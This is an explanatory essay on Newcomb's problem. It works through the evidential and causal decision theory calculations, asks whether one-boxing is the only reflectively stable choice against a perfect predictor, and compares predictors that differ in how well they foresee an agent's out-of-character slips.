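# Is one-boxing the only reflectively stable choice for an evidential decision theorist facing a perfect predictor?

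## What is Newcomb's problem, and what does it mean for a choice to be reflectively stable?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose when she does not know everything that affects the outcome. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and returned to it in 1974 and 1993 (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*). Philosophers still disagree about whether to take both of the boxes on offer or only one. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% would take both and 31.2% would take only one (Wikipedia, *Newcomb's problem*).

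### The boxes and the predictor

An agent, meaning whoever has to choose, faces two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing).

Before the agent chooses, a predictor studies her and forecasts what she will do. If it expects her to take only the opaque box, it puts the million inside, and if it expects her to take both, it leaves the opaque box empty. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, the predictor is a superintelligence from another galaxy that has been right in all 100 observed cases and flies off before the agent decides. In Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, it is a demon who scans her brain the night before. In both versions, she knows the rules and the predictor's record but not the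 forecast, and she wants only to get as much money as possible.

| | Opaque box full (forecast: one box) | Opaque box empty (forecast: both boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in either column. Decision theorists say that it therefore dominates one-boxing, and many of them consider this decisive. Schwarz reinforces the argument by imagining a friend who helped prepare the boxes and can signal which choice would pay better. The friend would signal "both" whether the opaque box were empty or full, so the agent can follow the advice without seeing the signal, or even having such a friend.

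The case for one-boxing starts from the fact that nearly everyone who took one box left with a million, while nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that the one-boxers got more because of what the predictor put in front of them, not because they took only one box. Similarly, buying a business-class ticket does not make people rich, even though people who fly business class are richer on average than people who fly economy.

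Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the forecast need not come before the choice. It could come at the same moment, or even afterwards, and the problem would be the same, provided that nothing the agent does can affect the forecast. Putting the forecast in the past is just a vivid way of ensuring this.

### Two rules for choosing

Both camps calculate an act's value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by a probability and adding the results. They disagree about which probability to use.

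Write P(full) for the agent's probability that the opaque box is full, and P(full | act) for her probability that it is full on the supposition that she performs a given act. The second is a conditional probability. D stands for the desirability of an outcome, which here is simply its value in dollars. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act with the highest evidential value, V:

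V(act) = P(full | act) × D(act and full) + P(empty | act) × D(act and empty)

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act with the highest causal expected utility, U. Since the agent cannot influence what is in the box, its contents keep their unconditional probabilities:

U(act) = P(full) × D(act and full) + P(empty) × D(act and empty)

The letters V and U go back to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who in 1978 distinguished an act's value as news (V) from its efficacy in getting the agent what she wants (U), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. The agent would be glad to learn that she was about to perform an act with high V. Causal decision theorists have several formulas for U, but they give the same answer to Newcomb's problem.

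Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, works the case through for a predictor that is 90% accurate whichever act the agent performs. If she one-boxes, the probability of a full box is 0.9. If she two-boxes, it is 0.1. Then:

V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

An evidential decision theorist therefore prefers one box by a wide margin. For the causal decision theorist, let q be the unconditional probability that the opaque box is full. One-boxing has a U of 1,000,000q, and two-boxing has a U of 1,000,000q + 1,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 for every value of q, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the choice. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, observes that causal decision theorists do not dispute the predictor's remarkable success, only whether the probabilities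 expressing it are the right ones to use in deciding what to do.

### How good the predictor has to be

The 90% is far more than EDT needs in order to favour one box. Let a be the probability of a full box given one-boxing, and b the probability of a full box given two-boxing. Then V(one box) is 1,000,000a. V(both boxes) is 1,001,000b + 1,000(1 − b), which simplifies to 1,000,000b + 1,000. One-boxing therefore comes out ahead exactly when

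a − b > 0.001

The 0.001 is the thousand divided by the million. If the predictor is equally accurate for both acts, with accuracy x, then a is x and b is 1 − x, and the condition becomes 2x − 1 > 0.001, which holds for any x above 0.5005.

| Accuracy for each act | V(one box) | V(both boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| 50.05% | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| 90% | 900,000 | 101,000 |
| 95% | 950,000 | 51,000 |
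| 100% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Lewis had the same result in a slightly more general form. He averaged the agent's confidence that the predictor is right given that she takes the thousand and her confidence that it is right given that she declines it. EDT favours declining when that average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. He remarked that this is not a high standard, and that even a quite unreliable copy of the agent, facing the same choice, could meet it.

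The choice depends on the gap between a and b, and a predictor can be highly accurate with no gap at all. Suppose 99 people in 100 take both boxes, and a predictor forecasts two-boxing for everybody. It is right 99% of the time, but it never fills the opaque box, so a and b are both zero, V(one box) is $0 and V(both boxes) is $1,000. An evidential decision theorist who knew how this predictor worked would take both boxes. Knowing that a predictor is 99% accurate overall is therefore not enough. She needs to know how accurate it is given each act, including the one she thinks she is unlikely to perform.

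### What "perfect" means

A predictor is perfect here if the agent is certain that its forecast matches her act, whichever act she chooses. Then a = 1 and b = 0. This rules out the $0 and $1,001,000 outcomes in the payoff table, so V is $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing.

The definition concerns the agent's certainty, and a flawless record alone is not enough for that. In Yudkowsky's story, the predictor has been right 100 times out of 100. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another success by dividing the number of successes plus one by the number of trials plus two, which gives 101/102, or about 99%. An agent who treats the predictor as perfect is going beyond its record, presumably because of what she believes about how it works.

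The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects as an oversimplification the view, held by some, that a perfect predictor settles the dispute by reducing the choice to a million dollars or a thousand. The one-boxer is certain to get her million, but since the box is already full when she chooses, she would still have done better by taking both. Lewis also held that it is rational to take the thousand however reliable the predictor is. Making the predictor perfect changes V a great deal but leaves two-boxing's $1,000 advantage in U unchanged.

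An agent facing a perfect predictor can also be certain that the forecast matches her act without being certain which act she will choose. For example, she might think it 30% likely that she will take one box. She then gives 30% to one-boxing with a full box, 70% to two-boxing with an empty box, and nothing to the two mismatches. Her probability that the box is full is still 1 conditional on one-boxing and 0 conditional on two-boxing.

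### Self-prediction and stability

That 30% is a self-prediction, the probability an agent gives to one of her own possible choices while she is still deciding. It usually rests on a self-model, meaning her beliefs about what sort of chooser she is and what she will do. Suppose a woman has set her alarm for a swim before work on forty mornings and has gone swimming on four of them. Her self-model is that she is the sort of person who turns off the alarm, and her self-prediction for tomorrow's swim is perhaps 10%. She can believe this and still be deciding whether to go. A self-model doesn't have to come from counting past cases. Spohn points out that people who stop to reflect often find that they had already decided, without ever having asked themselves the question.

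Textbook economic decision theory assigns probabilities only to states of the world, not to the agent's own acts. Huttegger notes that EDT and CDT both allow assigning probabilities to acts, although some philosophers doubt that a person can sensibly predict a choice she is still making.

The agent's prediction of her own choice affects U but not V. Let p be her probability that she will one-box, and suppose again that the predictor is 90% accurate for each act. Her unconditional probability of a full box is then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). If she is undecided, with p at one half, this is 0.5, and U is 500,000 for one-boxing and 501,000 for two-boxing. If she is 99% confident that she will two-box, the probability falls to 0.108 and U falls to 108,000 and 109,000, which leaves the ranking unchanged. V stays at 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing because it depends on the conditional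 probabilities, which are still 0.9 and 0.1.

A choice is reflectively stable if the agent's decision rule still recommends it once she believes she is the sort of person who makes it. To test an act, we suppose the agent is confident, though not certain, that she will perform it, then recalculate the values using her new probabilities and check whether the act still ranks first. The result depends on the decision rule. Two-boxing is stable for a causal decision theorist because it keeps its $1,000 advantage whatever she expects herself to do. For an evidential decision theorist facing the 90% predictor, one-boxing is stable and two-boxing is not, as long as her conditional probabilities don't change.

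But a and b may change. Someone convinced that she is a two-boxer may change her mind about what the predictor would have forecast if she unexpectedly took one box. If that brings the gap between a and b below 0.001, EDT will recommend two-boxing, and two-boxing can be a stable choice for her. The argument that only one-boxing is stable depends on the claim that a perfect predictor rules this out and a merely very good one does not.

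### Three tests with similar names

Writers on Newcomb's problem also use "stable" and "reflectively consistent" for choices or agents that pass other tests. The test just described is whether the rule still recommends the act given the agent's self-model. A second test is whether, once she had chosen the act, she would wish she had done the other thing with the contents of the box unchanged. Ratifiability is a technical version of this test. A third is whether she would keep the rule itself if she could replace it, in particular before the predictor had examined her.

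One person can pass some of these and fail another. Yudkowsky quotes a passage by the philosopher James Joyce about two women, Rachel and Irene, and a psychologist who acts as the predictor. Rachel is a causal decision theorist and takes the $1,000. Her rule recommends taking it even though she knows she is the type who does. Afterwards she does not wish she had refused, because $1,000 was the most she could get given what the psychologist expected of her. Yet she admits she wishes she were more like Irene, who is the refusing type and is now rich. Joyce sees no inconsistency in this, because Rachel can envy Irene's options without endorsing her choice. Yudkowsky thinks Rachel envies the choice itself and should simply have made it. There is less disagreement about preparing in advance. Causal decision theorists generally accept that someone who can bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor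 examines her should do so, since at that point she is causing the box to be full.

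## Why would a perfect predictor make one-boxing the only stable choice?

The argument comes from a reader's comment on Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making. The commenter said it matters quite a lot whether the predictor is perfect or just very good. He thought a very good predictor would most plausibly work by judging character. Such a predictor could be right about nearly everyone and still miss every case where someone acts out of character.

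He made the point with three imaginary people. Alf is 99% sure that he will take both boxes. Beth is 99% sure that she will take one. Charles has never heard of the problem and doesn't know what he will do. The remaining 1% for Alf and Beth is their slip rate, the chance that a whim or lapse leads them to do the unexpected thing. All three are evidential decision theorists who want only money.

### Facing a good judge of character

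The predictor sees that Alf is a two-boxer and leaves the opaque box empty. It can't foresee his lapses, so the box is empty even on the rare occasion when he takes it alone. These are the probabilities of the four possible combinations of act and contents, as Alf sees them:

| Alf | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 0 | 0.01 |
| Takes both boxes | 0 | 0.99 |

To get the probability of a full box given an act, divide the "full" entry in that act's row by the total of the row. For one-boxing this is 0/0.01, and for two-boxing it is 0/0.99. Both are zero, so Alf's choice is no evidence at all about what is in the box:

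V(one box) = 0

V(both boxes) = 1,000

EDT therefore recommends what Alf already expects himself to do, so he can know exactly what kind of chooser he is and remain that kind. CDT recommends the same choice.

Beth's table is the reverse. The predictor sees that she is a one-boxer and fills the opaque box, which stays full even if she takes both boxes by mistake.

| Beth | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
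|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 0.99 | 0 |
| Takes both boxes | 0.01 | 0 |

V(one box) = 1,000,000

V(both boxes) = 1,001,000

EDT now tells Beth to take both boxes, although she is 99% sure that she won't. The commenter thought her position was odd. If she goes on believing that she is a one-boxer, she gives herself only a 1% chance of making the choice that pays best, so she has to conclude either that she doesn't choose rationally or that she wants something other than money. He allowed that she might have trained herself in advance to take one box and know it. But if she is still working out which choice pays more, and expects to act on the answer, she can't remain 99% sure that she will take one box.

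Beth's self-model fails the test even though her expected winnings are $1,000,010 and Alf's are $990.

Charles takes longer to settle. Suppose he starts out thinking that he is equally likely to be an Alf or a Beth, with the same 1% slip rate in either case. If he takes one box, that is strong evidence that he is a Beth, and so that the predictor has filled the box. The probability of a full box is 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing, so:

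V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

One-boxing has a much higher expected payoff, and Charles starts to think of himself as a Beth. Once he is convinced of that, Beth's figures apply to him, and two-boxing is better by $1,000. He is sure he wants to make as much money as possible, so he can't keep expecting to turn down the extra thousand. After what the commenter calls some flapping about, he sees that he can keep only Alf's self-model, and takes both boxes. By thinking about the problem too much, he loses the better self-image and, if the predictor could foresee this, the million as well.

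All of this assumes that Alf and Beth are certain what type they are, and even a small doubt can change Alf's answer. If they have no doubt, the commenter's arithmetic is right. With a predictor of this kind, two-boxing is a stable choice for an evidential decision theorist and one-boxing is not.

### Facing a perfect predictor

Now replace the judge of character with a perfect predictor. Let p again be the agent's probability that she will take one box. The two combinations in which the forecast is wrong have probability zero, and the rest follows from p:

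| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | p | 0 | p |
| Takes both boxes | 0 | 1 − p | 1 − p |

Dividing each "full" entry by its row total, as before, gives:

P(full | one box) = p/p = 1

P(full | both boxes) = 0/(1 − p) = 0

The p cancels. It does so for every value strictly between 0 and 1, because the only thing that could go wrong is a row total of zero, and that happens only at the two ends. Putting these probabilities into the formula for V gives:

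V(one box) = 1 × 1,000,000 + 0 × 0 = 1,000,000

V(both boxes) = 0 × 1,001,000 + 1 × 1,000 = 1,000

So an agent who is almost sure that she will take both boxes gets the same two values as an agent who is almost sure that she will take one. Here are the three characters again, with Charles undecided at one half:

| | p | V(one box) | V(both boxes) | Expected winnings, given p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
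| Beth | 0.99 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | $990,010 |
| Charles | 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | $500,500 |
| Alf | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | $10,990 |

The last column is the average of the two values, weighted by how likely the person thinks each act is. This is how much money they expect to leave with, and it depends on their self-prediction. Alf expects much less than Beth. But EDT compares the two acts with each other, and that comparison is the same for both of them.

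Beth can now keep her self-model. She is 99% sure that she will do what her rule recommends, and she has no reason to hope that she slips. A slip would have earned her an extra $1,000 with the judge of character, but the perfect predictor would have foreseen it and left the opaque box empty, so she would leave with $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

This time Alf's prediction of himself is the unstable one. If he took one box, unlikely as that is, the predictor would have foreseen it and the million would be there. His rule therefore favors one-boxing by $999,000, even though he is 99% sure that he will take both boxes. If he means to follow his rule, he has to revise that prediction. As he does so, p rises from 0.01 towards 0.99 while V stays the same, so he never has a reason to reverse the revision.

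As before, Charles finds that one-boxing has the higher V and starts to think of himself as a Beth. Last time, a convinced Beth had a reason to take both boxes. Now she has none, so Charles sticks with one-boxing.

The result holds only for EDT. Two-boxing keeps its $1,000 advantage in U, so a causal decision theorist who thinks of herself as an Alf can continue to do so. The commenter thought her position was weaker here than against a fallible judge, however, because he found it hard to see how she could believe in a perfect predictor without also believing in some kind of backward causation.

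### The argument in steps

The commenter covered the case of a perfect predictor in a few lines, most of them about Beth. The full argument has four premises and three conclusions, and it depends mostly on the two premises in italics.

1. The agent wants only money and chooses the act with the highest V.
2. *She is certain that the forecast matches her act, and this holds for an act she thinks unlikely as well as for one she expects.*
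3. *She is never quite certain what she will choose, so p is always above 0 and below 1.*
4. A choice is reflectively stable only if her rule still recommends it once she is confident that she is the sort of person who makes it.
5. From 2 and 3, the probability of a full box is 1 given one-boxing and 0 given two-boxing, whatever p is.
6. From 1 and 5, her rule recommends one-boxing whatever p is, including when she is confident that she will two-box.
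7. From 4 and 6, one-boxing is reflectively stable and two-boxing is not.

Steps 5 to 7 follow from the premises. The first premise just specifies the kind of agent the argument is about, and the fourth defines "stable", so using a different test of stability would change the question.

Alf's two situations differ on the second premise. In his first table, all of the judge's error is in one cell, the 0.01 probability that Alf takes one box and finds it empty. The judge is 99% accurate overall but wrong in every case in which Alf takes one box. This couldn't happen with a 100% accurate judge, because any probability in that cell would be a probability of error. The best reason for thinking that perfection matters is that it rules out errors concentrated in the cases where they would affect Alf's decision.

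It also explains why premise 2 has to mention unlikely acts. To accept the premise, someone has to think that the predictor would have been right even if she had done something strange. If she believes it is "basically always right" while thinking only of what people normally do, she could agree that it will be right about her today and still assume that it would be wrong about a strange act. She would then have Alf's first table in mind, and under EDT she should two-box.

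The third premise matters less, but the division needs it. If Alf gave one-boxing a probability of exactly zero, the total of his one-box row would be zero, and P(full | one box) would be 0/0, which is undefined. EDT would then have no value for one-boxing to compare with that of two-boxing, unless it got the conditional probability in some other way. Alf's probability of one-boxing can be arbitrarily small, as long as it isn't zero. Even if he put it at one in a billion, V would still be 1,000,000 for one-boxing and 1,000 for two-boxing. The commenter needed little argument for this premise because the people in the comment have whims and lapses. This is true of people in general, but it is less obvious that every possible agent has them.

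### Are rare acts unpredictable?

Another reader of the thread doubted that Alf was stable even with the fallible predictor. The critic first assumed that the predictor is about equally accurate whichever act Alf performs, so one-boxing has a much higher V and Alf is 99% sure that he will make the worse choice. The commenter replied that his predictor would be wrong exactly when Alf one-boxes. The critic accepted that Alf should then take both boxes, but objected that this was importantly different from the standard Newcomb's problem. The reply also seemed to rest on the idea that an unlikely act must be unpredictable.

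The critic compared Alf to a fire alarm. Someone who checks an alarm every six minutes, a thousand times, will probably find it silent each time. But anyone who understands fire alarms still expects it to sound in a fire, and can predict the rare noise by finding out whether there is a fire. Alf's one-boxing might be similar. If something in his brain is going to make him act out of character today, a predictor that examines his brain closely enough might find it.

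The commenter had two answers. The first was that it depends on when the cause of the slip arises. If the cause is already there when the predictor scans Alf's brain, the predictor could foresee the slip, and he agreed that EDT and CDT might then give different advice. But a few neurons might fire at random after the scan and lead Alf to take one box. He thought no predictor could foresee this without seeing into the future.

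His second answer was that a predictor has little reason to look for Alf's slips even if it can find them. He compared a crude method, which classifies Alf as a two-boxer and leaves the box empty, with a more elaborate one, which simulates Alf with 90% accuracy for each act and follows the result. The commenter supplied the probabilities in the first four rows below, and the rest follow from them.

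| | Classify Alf as a two-boxer | Simulate Alf with 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0 | 0.009 |
| One box, empty | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Both boxes, full | 0 | 0.099 |
| Both boxes, empty | 0.99 | 0.891 |
| Chance that the forecast is wrong | 1% | 10% |
| Probability of a full box given one-boxing | 0 | 0.9 |
| Probability of a full box given two-boxing | 0 | 0.1 |
| V(one box) | 0 | 900,000 |
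| V(both boxes) | 1,000 | 101,000 |

The simulation is wrong ten times as often, so the predictor seems to have little reason to use it. The commenter compared this to forecasting rain in a desert. A weather model might predict rain on 90% of wet days and only 10% of dry ones, which is useful in most places. In a desert, a forecaster who ignores the model and says "no rain" every day will make fewer mistakes. Similarly, he said, if real fires are much rarer than malfunctions of the fire alarm, nearly every alarm is false, and people may stop responding.

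The desert argument holds up even if the predictor uses the simulation more cleverly. Suppose the simulation says that Alf will take one box. The probability of that result is 0.108, and the probability that the simulation says this and Alf really takes one box is 0.009. The chance that he will take one box is therefore about 8%, so the predictor should still forecast two-boxing. For someone as predictable as Alf, following a 90% accurate simulation makes the predictor less accurate than ignoring it would, and weighing it properly leaves the forecast unchanged.

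But this only shows what a predictor would do if it aimed to make as few mistakes as possible. The rules of Newcomb's problem don't specify that it has this aim, or that it sorts people by type first. The error rates in the table don't settle Alf's choice either, because he has a reason to take both boxes when facing the predictor that is wrong 1% of the time, and a reason to take one box when facing the predictor that is wrong 10% of the time.

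The desert argument also fails when the simulation is accurate enough. Classifying Alf as a two-boxer is wrong 1% of the time, so a simulation that is more than 99% accurate for each act does better. A simulation that is never wrong does better for anyone whose slip rate is above zero. Even a predictor that cared only about its success rate would then have a reason to predict slips, and this objection to premise 2 would fail. The commenter's other worry, about random events after the scan, would remain.

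The critic was not persuaded that imperfect predictors differ so much from perfect ones. Rare brain events have causes, just as common ones do, so a predictor that understands the causes of human behaviour well enough to be 95% accurate should also catch about 95% of a one-boxer's rare two-boxing. Someone who believes this will expect to lose money by two-boxing, and so will one-box stably. The calculation supports this conclusion if the predictor is 95% accurate for each act, because one-boxing then has by far the higher V and p cancels, as it does in the perfect case.

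A predictor can therefore make one-boxing the only stable choice without being perfect, as long as it is good at foreseeing slips. A perfect predictor must be good at this, but a high success rate doesn't show that a predictor is, and neither does the record of 100 correct forecasts in Yudkowsky's story. If each of those 100 people had a 1% chance of acting out of character, a predictor that judged character correctly but could never foresee a slip would still have about a 37% chance (0.99 to the hundredth power) of getting all 100 forecasts right.

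## How does the answer change as a very good predictor approaches perfection?

A predictor's overall success rate doesn't determine how accurate it is for each act. According to Neal's *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), Isaac Levi's *Newcomb's Many Problems* (1975) read "highly accurate" as a high success rate over all the players together. If far more people make one choice than the other, a high overall rate leaves open the probabilities that evidential decision theory needs, so Levi concluded that the problem has no determinate solution.

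The predictor that forecasts two-boxing for everybody is an extreme case, because it is accurate only if almost everyone takes both boxes. If a share f of the players take one box and a predictor is wrong about a share E of all players, it is wrong about at most E/f of the one-boxers, since at worst all its mistakes are about them. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, about 44% of those who picked a side would take one box. If they chose as they answered, a predictor with a 99% success rate would have to be right about nearly 98% of the one-boxers, which is far above the accuracy at which EDT recommends one-boxing. If only one player in a hundred takes one box, a predictor with the same success rate could be wrong about every one-boxer.

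So Levi's objection applies when the predictor's mistakes are about as common as the rarer choice, or more common. A perfect predictor is right about every one-boxer, however few there are.

### Stipulating the accuracy

The usual reply to Levi is that the problem stipulates the predictor's accuracy for each act. Neal stipulates that the predictor is equally likely to be right about those who take one box and those who take both. He thinks this is the natural reading because it measures the predictor's skill, regardless of how many people make each choice. Schmidtz and Wright describe how Richard Jeffrey's decision theory accommodates this stipulation. Jeffrey used one table for the desirability of each outcome and a second for the probability of each state given each act. Filling in the second table leaves nothing indeterminate.

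This reply needs one more condition, because an agent usually knows things about herself that an onlooker doesn't. If the judge of character faces a crowd of half Alfs and half Beths, an onlooker will find that the judge is right about 99% of the people who take one box and 99% of the people who take both, as the stipulation requires. But an Alf who knows he is an Alf still assigns zero probability to the box being full, whichever act he considers.

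Neal gives a similar example in which half the players decide to take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the groups apart is right about 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. But a player who has settled on 0.8 can work out that her box is full, so she is certain the prediction is right if she takes one box and wrong if she takes both. Neal therefore requires that nothing the player knows should change the predictor's accuracy given each act.

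He adds that this is easier to believe of a very accurate predictor. If it is right about 90% of people, a player may suspect that some odd trait puts her among the other 10%. If it is right about 99.99%, she will find it hard to believe that she is among the other 0.01%. This is a good answer to someone who thinks she is an unusual person, but it helps less with Alf, who is easy to predict and is worried about an unusual act.

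### A model with two characters

Alf is certain what sort of person he is. For an agent who is uncertain, let q be her probability that she has the one-boxing character and 1 − q her probability that she has the two-boxing character. Let e be the slip rate for both characters. The predictor always reads her character correctly and fills the opaque box if she has the one-boxing character, but it can't foresee a slip.

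| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | q(1 − e) | (1 − q)e |
| Takes both boxes | qe | (1 − q)(1 − e) |

Dividing each "full" entry by the total of its row gives the two probabilities that EDT uses:

P(full | one box) = q(1 − e) / [q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e]

P(full | both boxes) = qe / [qe + (1 − q)(1 − e)]

The forecast is wrong exactly when she slips. The predictor's overall accuracy is therefore 1 − e, whatever q is.

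Now let the slip rate be 0.01 and suppose that she gives only one chance in a thousand to being a one-boxer:

P(full | one box) = 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.00999) = 0.0902

P(full | both boxes) = 0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.98901) = 0.00001

V(one box) is about 90,200 and V(both boxes) is about 1,010, so one-boxing has a far higher expected value, even though she is almost sure that she is a two-boxer and the predictor can't foresee any of her slips. This is because a one-boxer is 99 times as likely as a two-boxer to take one box. If she takes one box, the probability that she is a one-boxer rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 11, and a 1 in 11 chance of a million is worth far more than a sure thousand.

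Here is the same calculation for other degrees of doubt, with the slip rate still at 1%:

| Her probability of having the one-boxing character | Her probability of taking one box | V(one box) | V(both boxes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0001% | 99 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.001% | 989 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.01% | 9,804 | 1,001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.10% | 90,164 | 1,010 |
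| 1 in 100 | 1.98% | 500,000 | 1,102 |
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 990,000 | 11,000 |

Two-boxing comes out ahead only in the top three rows. When q and e are both small, P(full | one box) is close to q/(q + e) and P(full | both boxes) is close to zero. EDT recommends one box when the gap between them is more than 0.001, so two-boxing wins only if

q < 0.001 × e (approximately)

With a slip rate of 1%, that is a doubt of about one in 100,000.

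Alf, in the top row, is 99% sure that he will take both boxes. Someone with a one-in-a-thousand doubt about her character is 98.9% sure that she will. Neither would notice so small a difference, yet EDT recommends opposite choices to them. Two-boxing is stable only if the agent is confident that she will take both boxes and also nearly certain that, if she did take one, it would be a slip and not a sign that she had misjudged herself.

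A smaller prize in the opaque box would favor two-boxing by raising the ratio of the small prize to the large one above 0.001. Neal notes that some versions of the problem make the large prize only ten times the small one. With a 1% slip rate, two-boxing would then survive a doubt of up to about one in 900.

The model is also symmetrical. Replacing q by 1 − q leaves the gap between the two probabilities unchanged, so a one-boxer and a two-boxer who are equally sure of their characters get the same advice. For an agent who is 99.9% sure that she has the one-boxing character, V is 999,990 for one box and 910,836 for both, so she can go on thinking of herself as a one-boxer. At that confidence, one-boxing is reflectively stable and two-boxing is not. The LessWrong commenter found the reverse for a very good but imperfect predictor, but his result holds only for people who are much surer of their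 character, such as those who are 99.9999% sure.

### Two limits that disagree

In this model, the predictor approaches perfection as the slip rate approaches zero. The effect on EDT's advice depends on how the agent's doubt changes as the slip rate falls.

If she is certain she has the two-boxing character, so that q is zero, she is in Alf's position at every slip rate above zero. Two-boxing stays $1,000 ahead even when the predictor is wrong only once in a billion times.

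Suppose instead that the slip rate is already zero and she has some doubt. Then q cancels, as p did with the perfect predictor, and one-boxing stays $999,000 ahead however small her doubt becomes.

Mathematicians write this as a pair of limits taken in different orders, starting with the inner one:

lim(e→0) lim(q→0) [V(one box) − V(both boxes)] = −1,000

lim(q→0) lim(e→0) [V(one box) − V(both boxes)] = 999,000

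If an evidential decision theorist is almost certain that she is a two-boxer and the predictor is almost perfect, what she should do therefore depends on the ratio of her doubt, q, to the slip rate, e. If q is k times e and both approach zero, P(full | one box) approaches k/(k + 1). When q and e are equal, V(one box) approaches 500,000. When q is 1/999 of e, V(one box) approaches 1,000 and the two acts tie.

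Evidence about her past choices would determine this ratio. Suppose she starts with even odds on the two characters and then recalls facing the same choice before, with a predictor of the same kind, and taking both boxes. Each such memory divides the odds that she is a one-boxer by (1 − e)/e, which is 99 when the slip rate e is 1%. Taking one box today would multiply the odds by the same number, so it would cancel the effect of exactly one memory.

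| Earlier choices, all two-boxing | V(one box), 1% slip rate | V(one box), 0.01% slip rate | V(one box) as the slip rate approaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 990,000 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| One | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Two | 10,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Three | 102 | 0.01 | 0 |

In the first row, V(both boxes) is 11,000 at the higher slip rate and 1,100 at the lower one. In every other row, it is between 1,000 and about 1,100.

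The third row is surprising because a better predictor makes the agent a two-boxer. If she remembers taking both boxes twice, she should take one box when the predictor is 99% accurate and both boxes when it is 99.99% accurate. People who rarely slip are easier to know, both for the predictor and for themselves. The near-certainty that a two-boxer needs is therefore easier to reach than the figure of one in 100,000 suggests. With a 1% slip rate, three consistent choices are enough.

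They are enough only if she completely trusts the model, in which there are two characters, character never changes, and slips are independent of one another. If she allows even one chance in 10,000 that she has become a one-boxer since those earlier choices, V(one box) rises back to about 9,800 and she should take one box. A real person could hardly rule out that possibility, leaving aside any change in her probabilities while she deliberates.

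### Fewer slips or better foresight

A lower slip rate makes people easier to predict, but it doesn't make the predictor any better at foreseeing slips. A predictor could also approach perfection by learning to foresee them.

Take Alf again, with no doubt about his character and a slip rate of 1%. Suppose the predictor foresees a share c of his slips and never mistakes his ordinary two-boxing for a slip. Then P(full | one box) is 0.01c/0.01, which is c, and P(full | both boxes) is zero. V(one box) is 1,000,000c and V(both boxes) is 1,000. Here is how the two kinds of improvement compare:

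| Overall accuracy | V(one box) if Alf slips less and the predictor foresees no slips | V(one box) if Alf slips 1% of the time and the predictor foresees more of his slips |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0 | 0 |
| 99.5% | 0 | 500,000 |
| 99.9% | 0 | 900,000 |
| 99.99% | 0 | 990,000 |
| 100% | undefined | 1,000,000 |

In the middle column, nothing changes until the predictor is perfect. Alf then never slips and is certain to take both boxes, so one-boxing has no value to compare. In the last column, EDT's advice switches to one-boxing once the predictor foresees more than one in a thousand of Alf's slips, which raises its overall accuracy from 99% to 99.001%. The advice then stays the same up to 100%. EDT can therefore give opposite advice for two predictors with the same success rate, the figure people usually quote.

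The same arithmetic covers uncertainty about how the predictor works. If Alf gives probability c to the predictor foreseeing his slips perfectly, and 1 − c to it not foreseeing them at all, P(full | one box) is again c. He has to be more than 99.9% sure that the predictor can't foresee his slips before EDT tells him to take both boxes. Remembering more choices doesn't help, because his doubt is about the predictor. If the predictor is Yudkowsky's superintelligence, it's hard to see what would justify that much confidence. Alf's best reason would be that his slips come from random events after the scan, but he would have to be sure that practically all of them do.

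### Does infallibility matter?

Nozick thought high accuracy was essential to the problem. Neal quotes his remark that the predictor must be "almost certain to be correct" and his guess that everyone would take both boxes if its probability of being right were only 0.6. Nozick defended one-boxing when the predictor is infallible and two-boxing otherwise. Neal thinks Nozick was wrong about what people would do at 0.6, and points out that many philosophers have since discussed predictors that are 90% or 95% accurate. Some papers deal specifically with infallible predictors, including *Newcomb's Perfect Predictor* (Hubin and Ross, 1985) and *Infallible Predictors* (1988).

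Gibbard and Harper held that an infallible predictor gives a causal decision theorist no reason to take one box. According to *Two-boxing is irrational*, they called a predictor infallible if it in fact always predicts correctly. Suppose such a predictor has foreseen that an agent will take both boxes. Gibbard and Harper deny that if she were to take one box, the predictor would have foreseen that instead. On their reading, the conditional describes what would happen if her act were different but the past were the same, so the box would still be empty. *Two-boxing is irrational* defends one-boxing and doubts that English conditionals always work this way, but it allows Gibbard and Harper to stipulate the meaning they need.

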